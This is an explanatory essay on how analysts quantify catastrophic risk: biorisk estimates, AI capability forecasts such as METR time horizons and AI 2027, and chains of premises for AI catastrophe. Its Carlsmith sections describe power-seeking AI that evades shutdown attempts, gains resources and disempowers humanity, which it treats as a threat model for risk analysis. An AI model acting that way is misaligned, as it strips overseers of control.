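Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their estimates from historical data omit "the primary source of future risk", which is technology that could let many more people build advanced bioweapons. This is the problem of growing potency, and an exponent fitted to past data cannot account for it.

They used the historical data anyway because the alternative was qualitative arguments about future technology, which they thought readers would dispute even more. That was reasonable for their purpose. They wanted to show that reducing extinction risk is worth the money even if the risk is low, so leaving out a reason to think the risk is higher makes their case harder to dismiss.

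Whether the choice of data affects their conclusion depends on how much one values future generations. They assumed that extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁶ years of life, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. Even at the lowest accident estimate, saving a year of life then costs $1,600, compared with at least $250,000 by preventing ordinary biological attacks.

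The result changes for a government that discounts future benefits by 5% a year. A year of life then costs $1,300 to $52,000 based on the survey, which is below the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable for health care. It costs $190,000 to $500,000 based on attacks and wars, and $330,000 to $16 million based on accidents. Such a government would have to decide which evidence to believe before deciding whether to spend the money.

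The philosopher David Thorstad thinks prominent estimates of existential risk from biology are too high. In *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, he notes that many leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, put the risk by 2100 at 1% to 3.3%. He first gave a dozen reasons why specialists in biosecurity and public health doubt such figures, then argued that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates do not overcome those doubts.

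Their own numbers partly support him. Over a century, the estimates from accidents, attacks and wars range from 0.0002% to 0.014%, at least 70 times lower than the figures he criticises. Only the survey comes close to 1%. Defenders of the higher figures can answer that the historical record does not reflect better technology, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie agree. But then the case for 1% or more has to rest on an argument about what that technology will make possible rather than on the historical data.

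### Asking forecasters instead

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer a pandemic. He needed an estimate that allowed for future technology, so he relied on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and subject experts debated long-run dangers and revised their answers.

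Clancy considers these the best forecasts anyone can feasibly get, because the participants had relevant skills, spent dozens of hours on the task and had incentives to do well. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers another number. The table gives the median chance that a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
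|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Converted to yearly risks, the experts' medians rise from about 0.15% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.05%. The experts apparently expected a dangerous period followed by better defences. No power law fitted to past attacks could produce this pattern.

The two groups' estimates up to 2100 differ by a factor of less than three. Clancy calculated that the experts' answers implied 20 times as many deaths each year and a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high. The groups disagree more about worse disasters, probably because past outbreaks give some idea of how a bad pandemic begins but almost none of how one could kill everybody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to choose their figure of 1 in 10,000 for this same step from a bad pandemic to extinction.

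Clancy's answer depends on which group is right. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should oppose faster science. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards.

Artificial intelligence has made the question of potency more urgent. Clancy cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the difficulty of the laboratory work, more than access to materials, had kept people from making bioweapons. AI systems could reduce that difficulty by giving expert help to people without training. An early study in 2023 found that chatbots could act as tutors for this purpose, but critics pointed out that it had not compared them with an internet search.

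In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how much AI would add to the risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing indicated that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate fell to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on AI models and on companies that make DNA to order.

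These forecasts quantify the growth in potency that the historical estimates omit, although the fivefold increase comes from people's judgement, not a record of AI-assisted attacks. It also concerns epidemics far too small to cause extinction, and AI might raise the risk of extinction by a larger or smaller factor. Multiplying Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate by five would give 7 in a million a year, still about a thirtieth of the 2008 survey's estimate.

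## The growing power of AI: which trend to extend

Most of the forecasters who judged how much AI would add to the risk of an epidemic expected AI to acquire the relevant laboratory skill years later than it did. Every estimate of harm from AI needs a forecast of AI's abilities, because the harm depends partly on what AI will let people do. Some analysts have tried to derive this forecast from general principles, such as how much computation a brain performs. Others measure recent progress and extend the trend, so they must choose what to measure and which years to include.

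The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.

### Computation in brains and in evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train an AI that transforms society. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, had taken about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many a transformative AI would need, so Cotra looked at natural processes that had produced intelligence.

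*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives figures for two of these "biological anchors". If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. The nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra also used the size of the genome and three estimates based on artificial neural networks. She spread 90% of her probability across the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to a guide to her report by the research group Epoch AI.

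Although the two figures differ by 17 orders of magnitude, the choice of anchor mattered surprisingly little. According to a 2026 essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, about twenty years too late according to the essay. It attributes most of the error to a different input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative AI, about 30% a year, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that doesn't exist yet. The actual rate for leading AI models was about 200%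 a year.

Together with smaller errors about spending and hardware, this meant that effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of its use) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

So the weakest part of the forecast was a choice of data. Image recognition was a reasonable reference class in 2020, when hardly anyone had measured algorithmic progress, but later research found that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input. The anchors will remain untested until someone builds a transformative AI.

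Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way to set limits on the date, a more modest use that suits it better. But the biological anchors report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect, so even its limits were probably too narrow.

### Laplace's rule with adjustable inputs

Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, tried to forecast AGI from much less information. Davidson's report imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort the field was making and that it had not yet built AGI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20% chance that AGI will be built between 2021 and 2036.

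Davidson thought this was too high for the same reason that the rule overstates other unprecedented events. It gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success, and the first ten years a 91% chance. Davidson therefore let the user choose the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, and n trials have failed, the chance of success within the next m trials is:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With N at 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%. With N at 100 it is 8.9%, and with N at 1,000 it is 1.5%.

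To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes. The first contained ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven past successes of this kind had taken a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, it makes success look more likely than it is, so Davidson lowered the estimate to a 25% chance within a century, which makes N about 300. The second class, inventions that transformed work and society, implied a probability below 1/130 a year, assuming there had been two. Mathematicians' record of settling notable conjectures implied about 1/170. The last class, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, gave an upper limit of 1/100.

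Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Alan Hájek was one of the report's reviewers.

The start date matters less when the first-trial probability is low. Starting in 2000, when a brain's worth of computation first became affordable, raises Laplace's 20% to 43%, because it discards 44 years of failure. With N at 300, the same change raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from a few decades without success.

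The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both were growing unusually fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials than in a typical field.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
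| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The entries are chances of AGI by 2036. Davidson's weighted average was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The same choice of exposure moved Harling's estimate from 1% to 90%. Davidson's results vary less because the low first-trial probability limits the effect of everything else. But someone still had to choose that probability, and Davidson acknowledged that relating the reference classes to AGI took "highly subjective judgments".

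The method also leaves out any evidence of how close AI has come. Davidson did this deliberately, to give readers a starting point they could update. The central version with yearly trials gave AGI only a 1.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so the fact that it had not arrived by then doesn't count against the estimate. But the omitted evidence has changed a great deal, and Davidson's own view has changed with it.

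### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The most widely used evidence of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of a few very slow ones. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

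An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two numbers determine the curve, with β at about 0.81. The curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks that take about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

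A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents often finish such tasks several times faster than people. A model with this horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

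METR also warns that its human testers come to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Which models set the pace

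METR estimates the trend by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a line to the logarithms of the horizons. Its first paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper said progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported the faster rate.

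In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. The table shows how long AI would take to progress from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks at each rate. If a month is 167 working hours, this is a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings.

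| Period | Doubling time | From one hour to one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 52 months |
| 2024 | 6.1 months | 45 months |
| 2025 to August | 4.4 months | 33 months |
| Since 2023, larger set of tasks | 4.3 months | 32 months |
| Round figure often used in 2026 | 4 months | 30 months |

The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Starting from one hour at that date, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches one-month tasks in mid-2029, and one that doubles every four months reaches them in September 2027.

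So far, the faster rates have matched new models more closely. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 50 minutes, doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of less than three hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, and doubling every four months would have given about five and a half hours. But even among these three models, the rate depends on which two are compared. The average doubling time is 5.8 months from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 and 3.9 months from o3 to Opus 4.6.

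Errors in the human times affect forecast dates less than the choice of doubling time does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a forum writer called ErnestScribbler, adjusted for failed human attempts and for how few people tried each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move any forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months. Using a seven-month doubling time instead of a four-month one moves the forecast date for one-month tasks by nearly two years.

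A more basic problem is that doublings may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AIs hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in measured horizons may come from models crossing the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes.

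The longest tasks are also the least well measured. In its release note for the larger set, METR (2026) reported having human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and said that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The seven-month trend would rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 29 hours by November, and the four-month trend would rise to about 57. Both exceed that limit, so by late 2026 the original kind of measurement could no longer distinguish the two trends.

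In November, METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

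### Different curves through the same points

Assuming that a trend is exponential is a choice, as a dispute over a well-known forecast showed. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might become superhuman. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, although their median dates were somewhat later. One of the models behind the forecast extended the trend in METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

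That June a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the model. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the whole infinite series takes 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point whether it started at one second or one hour, so the measured starting point has little influence on the forecast. The blogger also argued that the curve fitted the earlier data poorly, and that many other curves would fit at least as well and give very different dates.

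The table compares a plain exponential with a curve of this kind, both starting from a one-hour horizon.

| Horizon reached | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8 hours | 12 months | 11 months |
| 167 hours (one month) | 30 months | 22 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 57 months | 31 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 40 months |

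After three doublings, the curves are only about five weeks apart, far too close to distinguish with a few scattered measurements. But the dates when they reach ten-year tasks differ by more than two years.

Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, accepted several of titotal's corrections but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and a plain exponential never reaches infinity. This is a fair reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but not to think that each doubling will be 10% shorter than the last or that the speed-up has already begun.

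The first evidence showed slower progress than the curve predicted. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%.

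Their dates then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for such an AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by more than six months, and no measurement determines what that requirement should be.

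Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had acknowledged by August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including disagreement over how far growth would be superexponential. They had begun to combine time horizons with forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Using several records is an improvement, but someone has to decide how much weight each deserves. The three forecasters gave the most weight to the programmers' speed-up.

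### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid relying on one set of tasks. The index gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the gap between the two best predicts the results. Epoch can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks and keep extending the scale as old benchmarks become too easy.

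In November 2026 the two highest scores belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The index has no natural unit. Steady progress appears as a straight line on the index but as repeated doubling in time horizons, so an analyst can call the same models' progress constant or explosive depending on the scale. Similarly, if all edge lengths of an iron cube within a range are equally likely, equal ranges of volume are not. An analyst can use either scale to rank the models and find a break in a trend, but not to determine how many points or hours separate today's AI from AGI.

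### Records from real work

Models with high benchmark scores have not always done good work. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

AI companies have begun to publish their own records. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company said that its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated to them. The two statements are compatible, because an agent may succeed at some long tasks and fail at many shorter ones. But a reader would infer a much longer time horizon from the first statement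 alone than from the second.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such records with the forecasts. Naam used each model's score on Epoch's index to estimate its 80% horizon on METR's tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. The horizon on the *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam concluded that forecasters should use data from real work instead of benchmarks.

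The gap is evidence that benchmarks overstate how much ordinary research an AI can do alone, although its exact size depends on converting one scale into another. Company data have their own selection problem, because researchers decide which tasks to delegate and may hand over harder ones as their agents improve, which would hide progress. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, while METR's tasks are mostly ones that a person has completed. Critics also suggested that Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, might be well ahead of the other two companies.

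### A faster trend in late 2026

The most influential recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

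Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through better algorithms and more computation. If algorithms alone cause the doubling, progress on them must have sped up two- to threefold. That progress depends on both experiments and researchers' labour. If these matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raised this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and noted that Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain. On a simple extrapolation of this feedback, AI would reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, within a year.

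Six years earlier, Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. The new extrapolation deserves at least as much caution as the old one, because it extends about a year of faster progress at one company. At the bottom of METR's range, the same reasoning would imply that labour becomes only about twice as productive.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. They calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in February Lifland and Kokotajlo had found progress well behind it. Part of the change came from nine more months of progress, but the two assessments also used different data. The February assessment compared a range of numerical predictions with events, while the later one used the speed of research inside one company.

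In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Others tend to merge these two conclusions. The assessment also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments had already made extra labour useless, although that shortage could still slow progress later. METR (2026), which tested the model before release, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

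Well-informed people still disagree by more than a decade about when AGI will arrive. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most forecasts made in 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is near the early end. He sees at least an even chance that "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, will exist by 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil is nearer the late end and has argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that full automation will take much longer.

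Legg and Erdil are forecasting different events, and Legg's is much the easier to reach, so they disagree less than the dates suggest.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to infer from AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. People who think this progress will soon spread to work requiring judgement have reason to expect AGI within a few years. Those who give more weight to Epoch's office tasks or OpenAI's internal data can accept every data point on METR's chart and still expect AGI to take longer.

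### From capability to harm

Capability trends measure part of technological potency, but a forecast of potency does not give a probability of harm. In 1985, engineers could measure the thrust of a Shuttle booster accurately, but estimates of its failure rate differed by a factor of a thousand or more. An AI's time horizon is more like the booster's thrust than its failure rate.

The reliability that matters depends on the danger. An AI running a power station might have to be right more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5's curve reaches that level only on tasks of about half a minute. A criminal who could try an attack a hundred times might need just a 1% success rate. The same curve, extended far beyond its data, gives that rate on tasks of about 640 hours. But repeated attempts help only if each has its own chance of success, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near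 its horizon.

Harm also depends on who can use an AI, what it tends to do without being asked, and how well other people can defend themselves. When the forecasters of AI-assisted epidemics assumed stronger safeguards around an equally capable AI, their estimate fell almost fourfold. Even a perfect forecast of the AI's abilities would not have shown this difference.

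## Catastrophe from AI: chains of premises and panels of forecasters

Engineers could count the rockets that had exploded and the reactors that had melted down. No AI has caused human extinction or taken control from humanity, so analysts can't estimate the probability of such a catastrophe by counting past cases. Some break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, while others ask a panel of forecasters for the overall probability.

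### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate built from a chain of premises comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and political strategy, and that makes plans and understands how power over people could help it carry them out. If its objectives were faulty, such an AI might seek power that nobody meant it to have, because money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal.

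| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
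| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, includes futures in which people survive but have no say in what happens, so it is not an estimate of extinction.

The multiplication is sound, but all six inputs are judgements. The 65% draws on forecasts of AI progress by Carlsmith's colleagues and others. For the fourth premise, he expected smaller incidents to warn people of the danger, but he also thought less careful developers would use risky AI anyway and put pressure on the rest. For the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than losing control of the world.

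When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also worried that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress alone cannot explain the change, because even if the first premise were certain, the product would be only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about later premises, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

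### Extra steps and hidden connections

Carlsmith worried that the answer might depend on how many premises he listed, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Suppose an analyst replaces the fifth premise with three: the AI evades the first attempts to stop it, it gains enough resources to resist, and every later attempt to regain control fails. Only the description has changed, so the three probabilities should still multiply to 40%, which requires about 74% each. An analyst who gives each of them 60% gets 22% instead, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 5.1% to 2.8%. Six premises at 60% each would multiply to 5%, and ten to 0.6%.

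Ignoring connections between the premises can also make the result too low. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. The third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10% in a careful world, and 70%, 90% and 70% in a careless one. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 10%. But the chance that all three premises are true is 0.4% in the careful world and 44% in the careless one, which averages 22%. With Carlsmith's other three figures, the risk of catastrophe is then 11%, not 5%.

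An analyst can avoid this error by updating at every step. In this example, learning that the third premise is true makes a careless world seven times as likely as a careful one. The probability of the fourth premise should therefore rise from 65% to 84%, and that of the fifth from 40% to 66%. Carlsmith meant his probabilities to be conditional in this way, but he worried that people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true.

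As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is weak reassurance because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A shorter list isn't necessarily better, since it can hide steps that all have to happen. Any such list also leaves out catastrophes that happen some other way, for which he suggested adding a percentage point or two.

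### Replacing each number with a range

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* keeps Carlsmith's structure but uses a range of opinions for each step. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions set no deadline, excluded cases where people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task, and assumed that someone had invented AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

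Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results were common because a single low answer is enough to make the product low. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, not the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean is 2%, but someone who hasn't seen the toss should put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, the ordinary average. When the computer draws an answer for each step independently, the ordinary average of the results stays close to the product of the average answers, which is 18.7%. So uncertainty about the inputs does not by itself lower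 the risk. Bates accepts that people could dispute 1.6% as betting odds, and says the few very dangerous results keep the ordinary average high.

The random draws also combine one person's view of how hard AI is to make safe with another person's view of how hard it is to stop. People who are pessimistic about one are probably pessimistic about the other. If so, keeping each person's answers together would produce more very high and very low results, and a higher average.

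The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AI with the power to do great damage would disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. This step accounts for almost all the difference between the experts' overall risk estimates and everyone else's. Bates concluded that research on whether people could contain such an AI would do more to settle the question than research on any other step.

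### A tournament of forecasters

Asking forecasters only for the final probability avoids the problem of how many steps to list, although they may still have steps in mind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, knew that ordinary forecasting contests were badly suited to such long-range questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-range questions that are informative about the long run.

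Tetlock then helped organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the pathogen forecasts that Clancy used. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Clancy, participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then debated again in mixed groups and revised their forecasts.

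The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The participants who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but skill at predicting colleagues' forecasts is only weak evidence of understanding AI.

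The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about the risk from AI. It reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds.

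### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers in percentages were close to the experts'. In a follow-up, they instead showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

| Who answered, and how | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
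|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we cannot tell which mattered more. But people with a stable belief about that probability would not have given such different answers.

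Most respondents probably had no figure in mind and took their sense of a small number from the question, so the lower answer isn't their true belief either. Asteroids alone have about a 1 in 130,000 chance of causing extinction by 2100, based on an estimated risk of 1 in 10 million a year. The lower answer, a total risk of 1 in 15 million, is more than a hundred times too low even for that one danger, which astronomers understand well.

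Nobody gave this test to the experts or the superforecasters. Their answers would probably have changed less with the format, because superforecasters practise with probabilities and many experts had already formed a view. But the two groups' estimates for AI differ only by a factor of eight, so even a much weaker effect of format could be larger than that difference.

Wording can mislead readers as well as respondents. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its account of a later panel of AI experts, after critics including the blogger titotal objected to how it had presented one question. The question asked panellists to predict what the panel would eventually judge to have happened, rather than to estimate how likely an outcome was.

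### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
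| Best score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of these four outcomes alone favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so together they are little more evidence than one outcome alone.

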